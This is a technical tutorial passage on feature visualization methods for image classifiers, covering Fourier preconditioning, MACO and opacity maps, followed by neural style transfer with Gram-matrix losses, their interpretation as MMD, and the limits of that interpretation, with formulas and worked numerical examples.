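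*Feature Visualization* applies this idea with the Fourier transform. The parameters are the strengths and positions of the waves, and the program multiplies each wave by a factor that falls as its frequency rises. If the factor is one divided by the frequency, and two waves with frequencies 1 and 50 have equally large gradients, a plain gradient step changes the second wave 2,500 times less than the first, because the factor enters BBᵀ twice. Many programs use Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, which brings the ratio nearer to 50. High frequencies can still build up if the gradient keeps increasing them, so real edges are more likely to survive than under a blur.

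The factors are based on the statistics of photographs, in which neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values but different Fourier coefficients are close to independent. *Feature Visualization* scales the coefficients so that all frequencies have equal energy in the parameters, which makes a step of a given size about equally natural in any parameter.

In photographs, red, green and blue mostly rise and fall together. The Fourier transform does not mix colours, so *Feature Visualization* handles these correlations separately. It measures them in the training set and uses a Cholesky decomposition to write the table of correlations as a matrix L times its transpose. The program optimises three independent colour numbers at each frequency and multiplies them by L. Random changes to the three numbers then produce colour combinations like those in photographs, where brightness varies more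 than hue.

This approach is still common. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2026) uses it to visualise a hidden class that a classifier has absorbed into one of its known classes. The image is σ(FFT⁻¹(s ⊙ κ)), where s is the optimised spectrum, κ is a factor that decays with frequency and σ keeps the pixels between 0 and 1. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) attributes the suppression of noise to the Fourier form itself, but its formula has no decay factor. Without one, a Fourier transform does not change the steps of plain gradient descent, as in the example with a + b and a − b.

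*Feature Visualization* leaves open whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also leads it to better solutions. With ordinary gradient descent, the images kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, which suggests that the method is partly just slow. But preconditioning seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns even when every other regulariser was off. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* reports that the same change of basis also helps style transfer with networks other than VGG.

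### The 2017 recipe

*Feature Visualization* combined the colour-decorrelated Fourier parameterisation with random transformations. Unless the article says otherwise, its images come from 2,560 steps of Adam with a learning rate of 0.05. At every step, the program did the following in order:

1. Pad the image by 16 pixels on each side, to avoid artefacts at the edges.
2. Shift it at random by up to 16 pixels.
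3. Rescale it by a factor chosen at random from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a random whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop off the padding.

Later work often keeps this recipe but changes the numbers. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, for example, uses 2,048 steps of Adam in Fourier space for a network trained on microscope images of neurons, with rotations of up to 15 degrees and scaling between 0.9 and 1.1. It also limits the pixel values to the range the network normally receives and adds a penalty that favours dark backgrounds.

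The best settings depend on the target. When Szokalski and Modrzejewski tested the classic regularisers one at a time, weakening the high frequencies in the gradient helped or made no difference in nearly every comparison. Mild total variation and a blurred gradient improved the pictures of single channels, but even a little smoothing made those of sparse autoencoder features worse. No regulariser was enough without a suitable starting image, and every channel they tested collapsed into noise when it was missing.

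### MACO and the Fourier magnitudes

The 2017 recipe works less well on newer networks. Fel and colleagues used it to maximise the class scores of a vision transformer and compared the average spectrum of the resulting images with that of ImageNet photographs. The optimised images had far more energy in the high frequencies. They did not see this with older networks such as VGG, and they report that adding more transformations doesn't fix it. They suggest that the frequency factors no longer suppress the noise in very deep networks. A learned prior such as an image generator could remove the noise, but it would then be hard to tell the generator's contribution from the network's.

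Their own method, MACO (magnitude constrained optimization), replaces the factors with a fixed constraint. Each Fourier coefficient is a complex number r·e^(iφ). The magnitude r gives the strength of a wave, and the phase φ determines where its crests fall. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a large set of natural images, such as ImageNet, and optimises only the phases:

maximise over φ the average of L(Φ(τ(F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ)))))

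Here F⁻¹ turns the coefficients into an image, τ is a random transformation, Φ gives the network's activations, and L is the quantity to maximise. Noise can't dominate the image, because the high frequencies never have more energy than in an average photograph. The sum of the squared pixel values depends only on the magnitudes, so MACO also fixes the image's norm, as Erhan and colleagues did in 2009. MACO needs no penalty weight and has half as many parameters as the full Fourier method.

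Changing only the phases is enough to draw recognisable objects, because edges appear where many waves line up. Fel and colleagues cite experiments in which people recognised objects mainly by phase. *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* (2026) reports that several image classifiers also encode information in phase, although it uses "phase" to mean a Fourier phase in a ResNet and the sign of an activation in a vision transformer.

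MACO uses only two transformations. It adds random noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel and takes a random crop that covers a quarter of the image on average. A run takes 256 steps, a tenth as many as the 2017 recipe.

### How well MACO works

Fel and colleagues made 500 images for each of three networks, with each image maximising the score for one ImageNet class. Two of the networks, FlexiViT and ViT, are vision transformers. The third, ResNetV2, is a residual network, a convolutional network in which each block adds its output to its input. The researchers compared the images with photographs of the same class using a plausibility score and FID, both of which are better when lower. The plausibility score measures how far each image's activations in the network are from those of the photographs, while FID compares the images as a group with the photographs as a group.

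| Network | Plausibility score, MACO | Plausibility score, Fourier | FID, MACO | FID, Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 1473 | 1815 | 231 | 250 |
| ViT | 1097 | 1817 | 242 | 258 |
| ResNetV2 | 1248 | 1837 | 313 | 318 |

The FID differences are small, especially for ResNetV2. MACO may also have a built-in advantage on both scores, because its magnitudes come from photographs. This advantage does not as easily explain the results of a third test, in which Fel and colleagues showed the images to six other classifiers and counted how often these chose the intended class. The rates were 48% to 97% for MACO and 20% to 64% for the Fourier method, and MACO did better in all 18 pairings of networks.

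They also tested whether the images helped people predict a network's behaviour. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, with a square covering a different part of each, and had to say which copy activated a class unit more. Some had MACO images to help them, some had Fourier images and some had none. In the data from 174 people, MACO images multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about two or more, compared with having no images. Fourier images gave no significant improvement. The test covered only 19 classes in the output layer, where a unit's meaning is already known.

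A more natural picture doesn't necessarily activate the unit more. When Fel and colleagues removed the transparency mask, the crops and the noise from MACO one after another, the class score on FlexiViT rose from 5.1 to 11.7, but FID worsened from 211 to 325. They also acknowledge that some features may need an unnatural spectrum. For example, a neuron that responds best to a single set of fine stripes would need an image with nearly all its energy at one frequency, which MACO can't produce.

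*Back to the Baseline* (2025) uses MACO with the objective reversed, making the activations just before the last layer as small as possible to find images that contain no information for the network. Such images can stand in for "nothing" when researchers test explanations by deleting parts of a photograph. The results for nine models varied with the architecture, the training data and how the training images had been altered.

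MACO did poorly in a 2026 comparison. Zhou and colleagues visualized 100 features of DINOv3, a network trained without labels, and asked four people to rate from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of images showed a shared concept. MACO scored 1.92, and a method that guides a diffusion model scored 2.92, at similar activation levels. The MACO images often had high-frequency artefacts. The comparison covered only one layer of one network.

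### Vision transformers

A natural spectrum does not guarantee a useful picture. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* uses MACO to picture the neurons behind a classifier's prediction, then checks whether the classifier assigns the picture to the same class. ResNet-50 did so 92% of the time, but a vision transformer did so only 11% of the time. When the targets were features from a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons, the vision transformer's rate rose to 99%, while ResNet-50's fell to 83%. The optimisation method was the same, so the choice of target must have caused much of the vision transformer's low rate. The paper attributes this to transformers mixing many features in each neuron.

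Other work shows that methods without a learned prior can work on vision transformers. *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* (Ramtoula, Lajoie and colleagues, 2025) used an earlier technique by Ghiasi and colleagues to visualise randomly chosen neurons in five transformers with the same architecture but different training. Early layers showed simple patterns in all five. In later layers, CLIP's neurons seemed to respond to recognisable things, DINOv2's to complex abstract shapes, and those of the other three to textures.

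Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, restricted the Fourier method to get results from a 40-layer video transformer. TRIBE v2 predicts brain activity from the transformer's activations, and they optimised images to maximise its prediction for one brain region at a time. They used only shades of grey and optimised a 64×64 grid of frequencies for each 256×256 image, which rules out the finest detail. For a region known to respond to faces, all five runs produced eyes, noses or other facial features.

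Allowing colour barely changed the predicted activation, from 0.339 to 0.343, but added a fine tinted pattern on top of the face. In another test, starting at low resolution and adding detail later raised a measure of selectivity for the face region from 3.6 to 13.3. Even the grey image produced a predicted activation about four times as high as a photograph of a face did, so an image can look clean and still be very unlike the model's usual inputs.

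### Showing which parts of the picture matter

A clean image may still contain areas that hardly affect the target, especially if the target is a single neuron. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* deals with this by giving every pixel an opacity α between 0 and 1. At each step, the program lays the image over a new random background:

shown colour = image colour × α + background colour × (1 − α)

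The background has to change because a transparent area over a fixed black background would just be a black area, and the network might respond to the black. When the backgrounds are random, an area can become transparent without loss only if the target doesn't depend on what is there.

Optimising the activation alone would make the whole image opaque, because the optimisation has full control only over opaque areas. The article therefore multiplies the objective by one minus the average opacity. For example, an activation of 10 and an average opacity of 0.8 give 10 × 0.2 = 2. If fading the less important parts lowers the activation to 8 and the average opacity to 0.3, the product rises to 8 × 0.7 = 5.6.

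MACO gets a similar map with almost no extra computation. Backpropagation to the phases passes through the pixels anyway, so the program saves the pixel gradients from every step and averages them. Areas with large average gradients stay visible and the rest fade out. The map doesn't influence the optimisation. It shows where the gradient was strong, which is weaker evidence than a test with random backgrounds. In the study with participants, adding the map to MACO's images made no significant difference.

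### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine noise over the whole image | Unrestricted gradient ascent on pixels | Fourier parameterisation with random transformations |
| A regular checkerboard | Strided layers with uneven overlap | Random shifts at every step |
| Isolated bright spikes | Total variation with β = 1 in a network that pools | A larger β, at some cost in sharpness |
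| Soft or missing edges | Total variation or blurring that is too strong | A weaker penalty, a bilateral filter, or filtering of the gradient instead of the image |
| Unnatural tints or coloured noise | Red, green and blue optimised as if they were unrelated | Decorrelated colours, or shades of grey only |
| Noise that survives the 2017 recipe | A very deep residual network or vision transformer | MACO, or a low-resolution grid of frequencies |
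| A natural spectrum but no recognisable content | A target that mixes several features | A sparse autoencoder feature as the target |
| No sign of which areas matter | An objective that does not reward leaving areas out | An opacity channel with random backgrounds, or MACO's gradient map |

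## Transferring a style by matching content and style representations

Feature visualization needs regularisers because very unnatural images can produce very high activations. Neural style transfer uses the same optimisation loop and the same kind of network, but its objective compares the generated image with two real ones, usually a photograph and a painting. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge used no regulariser in *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), the fuller conference version of their 2015 paper on the same algorithm.

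The content representation is the photograph's activations in a fairly deep layer. It keeps the position of each activation, so it records what is in the photograph and where. The style representation is a set of statistics, taken over all positions, of the painting's activations in several layers. It records which patterns occur together but not where they occur. The algorithm then searches for an image whose content representation is close to the photograph's and whose style representation is close to the painting's.

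### The procedure

Gatys and colleagues used the convolutional and pooling layers of VGG-19 and left out the fully connected ones, so the images can be any size. The layer names count blocks, each of which ends in a pooling layer. For example, conv4_2 is the second convolutional layer in the fourth block. The program does the following:

1. Resize the painting to the size of the photograph, so that the network measures both on a comparable scale.
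2. Run the photograph through the network once and store its activations in conv4_2.
3. Run the painting through the network once and store a Gram matrix, defined below, for each of the layers conv1_1, conv2_1, conv3_1, conv4_1 and conv5_1.
4. Fill a new image with white noise, in which every pixel is random.
5. Run the new image through the network, and compute a content loss against the photograph and a style loss against the painting.
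6. Backpropagate the weighted sum of the two losses to the pixels.
7. Change the pixels with an optimiser called L-BFGS and go back to step 5.

The formulas need a little notation. Layer l has N_l channels, and each channel's feature map has M_l positions. F_ij is the activation of channel i at position j for the generated image, and P_ij is the same activation for the photograph. The content loss is

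L_content = ½ Σ_ij (F_ij − P_ij)²

This is the matching loss from the four-pixel example, summed over a whole layer. Its derivative with respect to F_ij is F_ij − P_ij where the activation is positive, and zero where the ReLU has set the activation to zero.

The Gram matrix is a table with one row and one column for each channel. The entry for channels i and j is the inner product of their feature maps:

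G_ij = Σ_k F_ik F_jk

The sum runs over all positions k, so the result does not depend on where in the image the activity occurred. An entry is large if its two channels tend to be strongly active in the same places. Each diagonal entry pairs a channel with itself and measures how strongly that channel is active overall. Gatys and colleagues call the entries correlations, although a true correlation would first subtract each channel's average.

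If A is the painting's Gram matrix in layer l and G is the generated image's, the style loss for that layer is

E_l = 1/(4 N_l² M_l²) · Σ_ij (G_ij − A_ij)²

and the total loss combines everything:

L_style = Σ_l w_l E_l

L_total = α L_content + β L_style

The weights w_l set the importance of each style layer, and α and β set the balance between the photograph and the painting.

Plain gradient descent uses only the slope at the current image. L-BFGS also estimates how the slope changes as the image changes, which helps it choose a better direction and length for each step. Calculating this exactly would require a table of second derivatives for every pair of pixel values, which would have about 618 billion entries for a colour image 512 pixels square. L-BFGS instead approximates the table's effect from a short history of recent gradients. Gatys and colleagues found that L-BFGS worked best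 for image synthesis.

### A worked example with two channels

A small layer with two channels and four positions can show what each loss measures. Suppose a reference image produces the activations (1, 0, 2, 0) in one channel and (0, 1, 2, 0) in the other. Multiplying each channel by itself position by position and adding the products gives 1 + 4 = 5, and doing the same with the two different channels gives 2 × 2 = 4. The table compares three possible generated images with this reference, which serves as both the photograph and the painting.

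| Activations of the generated image | Gram entries (G₁₁, G₂₂, G₁₂) | Content loss | Style loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 2, 0) | 5, 5, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 2, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1, 0) | 5, 5, 4 | 6 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 0, 1) | 5, 5, 2 | 5 | 8/256 ≈ 0.031 |

In the second row's image, the activations of both channels move together to new positions. For example, those from the third position are now at the second. The Gram matrix is unchanged, so the style loss stays at 0, but the content loss rises to 6 because the layout is different.

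The image in the third row reorders only the second channel. Each channel still contains the same four numbers, but the two strong activations no longer occur at the same position, so the cross term falls from 4 to 2. This term appears twice in the table, as G₁₂ and G₂₁, so the squared differences add up to 8, which is then divided by 4 × 2² × 4² = 256. If one channel detected blue and the other detected curved strokes, this image would have as much blue and as many curves as the reference but fewer blue curves.

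The gradient shows how the program would repair this. The derivative of the style loss with respect to a positive activation is

∂E_l/∂F_ij = 1/(N_l² M_l²) · Σ_m (G_im − A_im) F_mj

In the third row, this gives derivatives at the first position of −1/16 for the first channel and −1/32 for the second. The derivative is zero everywhere else once the ReLU has blocked the gradients of inactive units. Gradient descent therefore strengthens both channels at the only position where both are already active. This also pushes the diagonal entries above 5, so later steps have to weaken the channels at other positions.

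### Texture synthesis and inversion

The content loss comes from the inversion experiments by Mahendran and Vedaldi, who searched for images that reproduce a photograph's activations. They needed two regularisers, total variation and a penalty on extreme pixel values. Gatys and colleagues dropped both and suggested that the style statistics from the lower layers might act as a prior specific to the painting. This is plausible because the Gram matrix of the first layer records how strongly the painting activates simple edge and colour filters, and an image full of pixel noise would probably not match it.

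The style loss comes from earlier work on texture synthesis. A texture here is an image of repeated elements with some random variation, such as bark or gravel. Parametric texture synthesis measures statistics of an example image, then finds a new image with the same statistics. If the statistics are well chosen, the new image looks like another piece of the same material.

The vision scientist Béla Julesz suggested in 1962 that textures would look alike at a glance if their pixels had the same statistics up to some order. Second-order statistics describe how often each pair of pixel values occurs at a given distance and direction from each other. He and his colleagues later proposed that second order was enough, then disproved this with pairs of textures that looked different despite having identical second-order and even third-order statistics.

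Portilla and Simoncelli (2000), in *A Parametric Texture Model based on Joint Statistics of Complex Wavelet Coefficients*, measured statistics on the outputs of filters instead of on pixels. Their filter bank, called a steerable pyramid, splits a greyscale image into four scales and four orientations. From this they computed 710 numbers of several kinds:

- The distribution of grey levels, in the image and in blurred versions of it.
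- Correlations between nearby values in those blurred versions, which capture repetition.
- Correlations between the strengths of the filter outputs at neighbouring positions, orientations and scales, which capture edges and corners.
- The relative phase of filter outputs at neighbouring scales, which separates edges from lines and captures shading.

They chose these by trial and error. They synthesised a large library of textures, grouped the failures by what was visibly missing, and added a statistic to capture the missing property. They then checked that every earlier statistic was still necessary by finding a texture that failed without it. One clear failure is enough to show that a set of statistics is incomplete, but no number of successes can show that it works for every texture.

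To make a new texture, Portilla and Simoncelli started from noise and repeatedly adjusted the image to satisfy each group of statistics in turn. They could not guarantee that this would converge, but it did in about 50 rounds for the hundreds of textures they tried. The results included convincing copies of both textures in one of Julesz's pairs.

In *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) replaced the filter bank with VGG-19 and the hand-picked statistics with Gram matrices. They started from noise and minimised the style loss alone. With only the first layer, the results had little structure. As they added layers, larger structures appeared, and with all layers up to the fourth pooling layer, the textures were almost indistinguishable from the originals.

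That version of the model contains about 852,000 statistics, far more than necessary. Keeping one layer per scale reduced the number to 177,000 with hardly any loss of quality. Gatys and colleagues reduced it to about 10,000 by compressing the activations before computing the Gram matrices. Even 1,024 channel averages, with no information about pairs of channels, gave interesting textures. Very regular patterns such as brick walls remained difficult to reproduce.

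Some of the texture results suggest that the Gram matrix does not fully separate style from content. One texture contained a yellow box near its bottom left corner, and the box reappeared near the same corner in the synthesised versions, although a Gram matrix stores no positions. Gatys and colleagues found that some channels are strongly active only along the border, so their values in the Gram matrix carry information about position. They suggest this might happen because VGG-19 adds zeros around the edges of its feature maps, but they did not test this.

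Gatys and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to recognise ImageNet categories using only the Gram matrix of the last pooling layer. The correct category was among its top five guesses 87.7% of the time, compared with 88.6% for the full network. The Gram matrix therefore discards the arrangement of a picture but keeps nearly all the information about which objects are in it. In this method, "style" and "content" are closer to local patterns and layout than to what art historians mean by those words.

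Gatys and colleagues judged their textures by eye. *A parametric texture model based on deep convolutional features* reports a more careful test, in which observers tried to tell synthesised textures from the originals. It compares the VGG-19 model with a version of it that also matches the power spectrum and with Portilla and Simoncelli's model, and concludes that textures based on VGG-19 features closely resemble the originals.

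That does not make VGG-19 a good model of human texture perception. In *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026) showed 51 people three greyscale textures for a fifth of a second and asked which was the odd one out. The textures included photographs and synthetic versions made by methods including Gatys's and Portilla and Simoncelli's. The activations of three vision transformers predicted people's performance better than those of VGG-19. VGG-19 was the only convolutional network, and the networks also differed in how they were trained, so architecture is only one possible explanation.

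### Layers, weights and other settings

In their 2016 paper, Gatys and colleagues tested how the choice of content layer affects the result. They applied the style of a Lyonel Feininger painting to the same photograph twice, with the same weights, once with the content loss at conv2_2 and once at conv4_2. With conv2_2, the result kept much of the photograph's fine detail, and the painting's texture looked laid over the photograph. With conv4_2, the edges and colours changed to suit the painting while the objects stayed recognisable.

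The inversion experiments explain the difference. Early-layer activations determine the pixels almost exactly, so an image that matches them cannot change much to reduce the style loss. At conv4_2, many images with different details produce similar activations, so the optimisation can change those details to reduce the style loss.

Gatys and colleagues gave each of the five style layers a weight of 1/5. Using only the lower layers reproduces small patches of colour and texture. Adding higher layers reproduces larger structures and makes the picture smoother and more continuous. The five Gram matrices contain about 306,000 different numbers, whatever the size of the painting. Later work varies the choice of layers. *Optimization and Mobile Deployment for Anthropocene Neural Style Transfer* (2026), which transfers the look of industrial materials such as pipes and cables, uses four layers of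 the smaller VGG-16: conv1_2, conv2_2, conv3_3 and conv4_3.

The ratio α/β sets the balance between content and style. At 0.0001, the result is a textured version of the painting with hardly any trace of the photograph. At 0.1, the photograph is easy to recognise but has little of the painting's style. Gatys and colleagues used values between these for their best-known pictures, which show a riverfront in Tübingen in the style of several painters. For example, they used 0.0008 for van Gogh's *The Starry Night* and 0.005 for Munch's *The Scream*. The 2015 version of their paper gives 0.001 for both, so these values are rough guides.

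The content and style losses are on different scales, so a content-to-style weight ratio of 0.001 does not make content count a thousandth as much as style. For an image 512 pixels square, conv4_2 has 64 × 64 positions and 512 channels, so the content loss sums about 2.1 million squared differences. The style loss has a large divisor that cancels the effect of image size. Doubling the image's width and height makes the content loss about four times larger but barely changes the style loss, so the same ratio gives the photograph's content about four times as much weight relative to style.

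Gatys, Ecker and colleagues (2016) removed this dependence in *Controlling Perceptual Factors in Neural Style Transfer* by averaging the content loss over channels and positions. At this image size, a ratio of 0.001 under the earlier formula gives the same balance as a ratio of roughly 1,000 under theirs. Settings copied from one implementation to another can therefore fail badly if the formulas differ.

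Gatys and colleagues also made two changes to VGG-19. They rescaled the weights so that every channel has an average activation of 1 across images and positions, which leaves the network's output unchanged and keeps any channel from dominating the losses just because its activations are large. They also replaced max pooling with average pooling, which improved gradient flow and gave slightly more appealing pictures. Muzellec and colleagues later found that max pooling adds high frequencies to the gradient, which is consistent with this result.

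The starting image mattered less. Starting from the photograph or the painting instead of noise biased the result somewhat towards that image's layout, but the overall outcome was similar. Starting from noise has the advantage that every run gives a different picture.

### Resolution, time and noise

Gatys and colleagues considered resolution the most serious limit of their method. Their images were about 512 × 512 pixels, and each could take up to an hour to generate on one graphics processor. Larger images take longer because the pixels to optimise and activations to compute increase in proportion to the image's area.

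Memory use grows in the same way, because backpropagation needs the stored activations of every layer. *Scaling Painting Style Transfer* (Galerne, Raad and colleagues, 2022) reports that an image 1,024 pixels square needed 2.6 gigabytes and one 2,048 pixels square needed 10.2 gigabytes. An image 4,096 pixels square needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte processor had.

The result also changes with resolution, so more memory alone would not solve the problem. Each unit depends on an area of fixed pixel size, which covers a smaller part of the scene in a larger image. At 3,000 × 3,000 pixels, only very small structures take on the painting's style. In *Controlling Perceptual Factors in Neural Style Transfer*, Gatys and colleagues found that about 500 × 500 pixels worked best for VGG-19.

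Their solution was to work from coarse to fine. The program shrinks both images to about 500 pixels square, transfers the style, enlarges the result, and uses it as the starting image for a second transfer at full resolution. The second transfer adds fine detail, removes much of the low-level noise, and needs 2.5 times fewer steps than it otherwise would.

Gatys and colleagues observed that the optimisation tends to preserve structures larger than the areas the style layers cover. They note that this is not guaranteed and depends on the optimiser, but it held for L-BFGS. The starting image therefore matters a great deal at high resolution, although it had little effect at 512 pixels.

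Galerne and colleagues combined this approach with computing the gradient in pieces. In the derivative of the style loss given earlier, the value at position j depends only on the activations at that position and the difference between the two Gram matrices. The program can therefore process the image in blocks, in two passes. The first pass adds up each block's contribution to the Gram matrices, and the second uses the completed matrices to backpropagate through one block at a time. Each block needs a margin of 256 pixels because units near its edge also depend on pixels outside it.

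This gives the same gradient as the original method, apart from small numerical errors, and works for images up to 20,000 pixels square. It is still far slower than networks trained to transfer style in a single pass. On a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, an image about 2,000 pixels on a side took four minutes, and one about 16,000 pixels on a side took almost seven hours.

Gatys and colleagues also reported faint noise that resembled the network's own filters. It is hard to see in an imitation of a painting but more noticeable when both images are photographs. When they transferred the look of New York at night to a daytime photograph of London, the result had much of the right colour and lighting but was not fully photorealistic. Later formulations often bring back a regulariser to reduce such noise. The survey *Style Transfer* (Zhang and Tang, 2025) gives the standard objective as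 the sum of a content term, a style term and a total variation term.

### Control over colour, region and scale

A more basic difficulty is that style has no agreed definition. Gatys and colleagues note that it might include brush strokes, colours, dominant shapes, composition and subject. An image in the style of *The Starry Night*, for example, must contain something like its stars, which could also count as content. They call a transfer successful if the result looks like the painting but shows the objects and scenery of the photograph, and they acknowledge that this test is neither precise nor universally accepted.

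One practical response is to let the user choose which parts of a style to transfer. Colour is the simplest case. The original method copies the painting's colours, so a photographed farmhouse can end up with the palette of a van Gogh. *Preserving Color in Neural Artistic Style Transfer* (Gatys, Bethge and colleagues, 2016) proposed two ways to keep the photograph's colours, and the later paper on control compares them.

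The first option is to transfer style using only the brightness of the two images and then add back the photograph's colours. If the two differ a lot in brightness, the program first adjusts each pixel L_S of the painting:

L_S′ = (σ_C/σ_S)(L_S − μ_S) + μ_C

Here μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of brightness in the photograph (C) and the painting (S). The method preserves the photograph's colours exactly, but a single brushstroke may change colour partway along, which real paint would not do.

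The alternative is to recolour the painting before the transfer, so that the averages and correlations of its red, green and blue values match the photograph's. The strokes in the result then look like solid areas of paint, but the colours are only approximately right because a simple recolouring rarely matches two palettes perfectly.

Control over regions addresses a different failure, in which the texture of the ground in a painting appears in the sky of the photograph. The user marks corresponding regions in both images, such as sky and ground, and the program computes a separate Gram matrix for each region r:

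G^r_ij = Σ_k (T^r_k)² F_ik F_jk

The mask T^r is zero outside the region, and its squared values add up to 1. The sky of the photograph then has to match only the sky of the painting. The regions can also come from different paintings.

Shrinking the mask to the size of each feature map often failed, because units near a boundary depend on pixels from both sides of it. Gatys and colleagues got better results by applying the mask only to units whose whole input area lies inside the region and adding a Gram matrix for the entire image. They also tried a method that needs less computation, which treats the masks as extra channels in a single Gram matrix. The entries this adds are only the total activation of each channel in each region, and the method reproduced textures less well.

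Scale is harder to control. The Gram matrix of a high layer also contains much of the information about fine detail, so matching one painting's brushwork at the lower layers and another's large shapes at the higher layers creates conflicting targets. Gatys and colleagues instead create a new style image first. They start from the painting with the large shapes and match only the low-layer Gram matrices of the painting with the brushwork, with no content loss. This changes the fine texture but keeps the large shapes. The resulting image then serves as the style image for an ordinary transfer.

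All these controls change the input images or restrict where the program computes the statistics. Gatys and colleagues could not offer a more direct control, such as a setting for brushstroke length, because it is unclear how the visible aspects of a style correspond to the entries of a Gram matrix.

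## Choosing the style statistic and the network

Dividing an entry G_ij of a Gram matrix by the number of positions gives the average product of channels i and j, which equals their covariance plus the product of their means. The original style loss compares these averages for every pair of channels in a layer. The loss worked, but for two years nobody explained why these averages, which have no obvious visual meaning, should capture a style.

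### Style transfer as matching distributions

In *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2017) treated each position in a layer as one sample, described by a vector with one activation per channel. They proved that the style loss measures a distance between the samples from the generated image and those from the painting.

Let f_k be the vector at position k of the generated image and s_m the vector at position m of the painting, with entries F_ik and S_im for channel i. The first step is to expand the squared difference between the two Gram matrices:

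Σ_ij (G_ij − A_ij)² = Σ_ij G_ij² + Σ_ij A_ij² − 2 Σ_ij G_ij A_ij

Each Gram entry is itself a sum over positions. Writing out the last term gives

Σ_ij G_ij A_ij = Σ_ij Σ_k Σ_m F_ik F_jk S_im S_jm

For any pair of positions k and m, the factors containing i separate from those containing j, and each group adds up to the same dot product:

Σ_ij G_ij A_ij = Σ_k Σ_m (Σ_i F_ik S_im)(Σ_j F_jk S_jm) = Σ_k Σ_m (f_k · s_m)²

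The other two terms work the same way, so

Σ_ij (G_ij − A_ij)² = Σ_k Σ_m [(f_k · f_m)² + (s_k · s_m)² − 2(f_k · s_m)²]

Dividing the right-hand side by M² gives a standard quantity in statistics, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with the kernel k(x, y) = (x · y)². The style loss for a layer with N channels is this squared MMD divided by 4N².

An MMD compares two sets of samples by converting each sample x into a longer list of numbers φ(x), averaging the lists within each set, and measuring the distance between the two averages. The kernel k(x, y) is the dot product of φ(x) and φ(y), so the distance can be computed without writing the lists out. For two channels and the kernel (x · y)², the list is (x₁², x₂², √2·x₁x₂). Averaging it over the samples gives the Gram entries divided by M, with the cross term multiplied by √2 because it appears twice in the matrix.

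In the earlier two-channel example, the reference image had activations (1, 0, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 2, 0), so its four samples are (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 2) and (0, 0). The generated image, with its second channel reordered, has the samples (1, 2), (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1). The squared dot products add up to 82 within the reference, 58 within the generated image and 66 between them. This gives 82 + 58 − 2 × 66 = 8, which matches the sum of squared differences between the Gram matrices.

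If style transfer matches distributions, other measures of distance between distributions should work too. Li and colleagues tried several on VGG-19, adjusting the style weight for each to keep the gradients similar in size. The linear kernel x · y compares only the average of each channel. It gave comparable pictures with less computation, although in the higher layers it produced thick strokes where the quadratic kernels gave finer texture. They judged the pictures by eye and concluded that style transfer does not require products of pairs of channels.

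Computing the MMD with most kernels means evaluating the kernel on every pair of positions. A 512 × 512 image has 262,144 positions in the first layer of VGG-19, which makes about 69 billion pairs. The quadratic kernel avoids the pairwise computation because the Gram matrix needs only one pass over the positions. Li and colleagues estimated the MMD for a Gaussian kernel from a sample of M pairs.

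*Scheduled Style Injection* (Kulkarni, 2026) still cites the proof of the distributional view as the theoretical grounding for style transfer, although its method inserts features from the painting into a diffusion model and does not match Gram matrices.

### What the Gram matrix leaves undetermined

The proof shows that equal distributions give a style loss of zero. The converse fails because the kernel (x · y)² compares too few properties of the distributions. Suppose a layer has one channel and four positions. The activations (2, 2, 2, 2) give a Gram entry of 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16, and (4, 0, 0, 0) also gives 16. The channel is moderately active everywhere in the first case, with a mean of 2, and strongly active at one position in the second, with a mean of 1. The style loss between them and its gradient are both zero.

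Risser, Wilmot and Barnes (2017), in *Stable and Controllable Neural Texture Synthesis and Style Transfer Using Histogram Losses*, explained the general pattern. For a single channel,

G/M = σ² + μ²

where μ is the mean and σ² the variance. In the example, both sides equal 4, as 0 + 4 in one case and 3 + 1 in the other. An image can therefore trade average activation for contrast without changing its Gram matrix.

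Adding channels adds constraints, but it also gives the features more ways to change. Risser and colleagues considered changes that mix the channels linearly and add a constant to each. With 64 channels, such a change has 4,160 adjustable numbers, while keeping the Gram matrix fixed and setting every channel's variance to a chosen value imposes only 2,144 conditions. They searched numerically for solutions with 1 to 16, 32 and 64 channels and found one in every case.

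This argument assumes that every set of activations the equations allow can come from some image, which is not guaranteed, especially when several layers must match at once. But Risser and colleagues did observe the predicted fault. Brightness and contrast drifted across textures made with the Gram loss, and the drift was worse in larger textures.

Huang and Gupta (2020), in *Style is a Distribution of Features*, pointed out another ambiguity. Reversing the sign of every activation leaves (x · y)² unchanged, so a layer in which every activation is 1 has the same Gram matrix as one in which every activation is −1. A ReLU removes negative values, so this can happen only if the program reads the activations before the ReLU. It can then occur in versions of VGG with batch normalisation, which shifts each channel's average to about zero. Huang and Gupta found that the Gram loss works much worse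 on VGG-19 with batch normalisation and suggested this ambiguity as a major reason, but they did not test it separately.

### Statistics that match more

Sorting the activations removes the ambiguity for a single channel, because two sorted lists are identical only if they contain the same values the same number of times. The two sets of activations above, once sorted, are (2, 2, 2, 2) and (0, 0, 0, 4). They differ by 2 at every position, so the mean squared difference is 4, whereas the Gram loss was zero.

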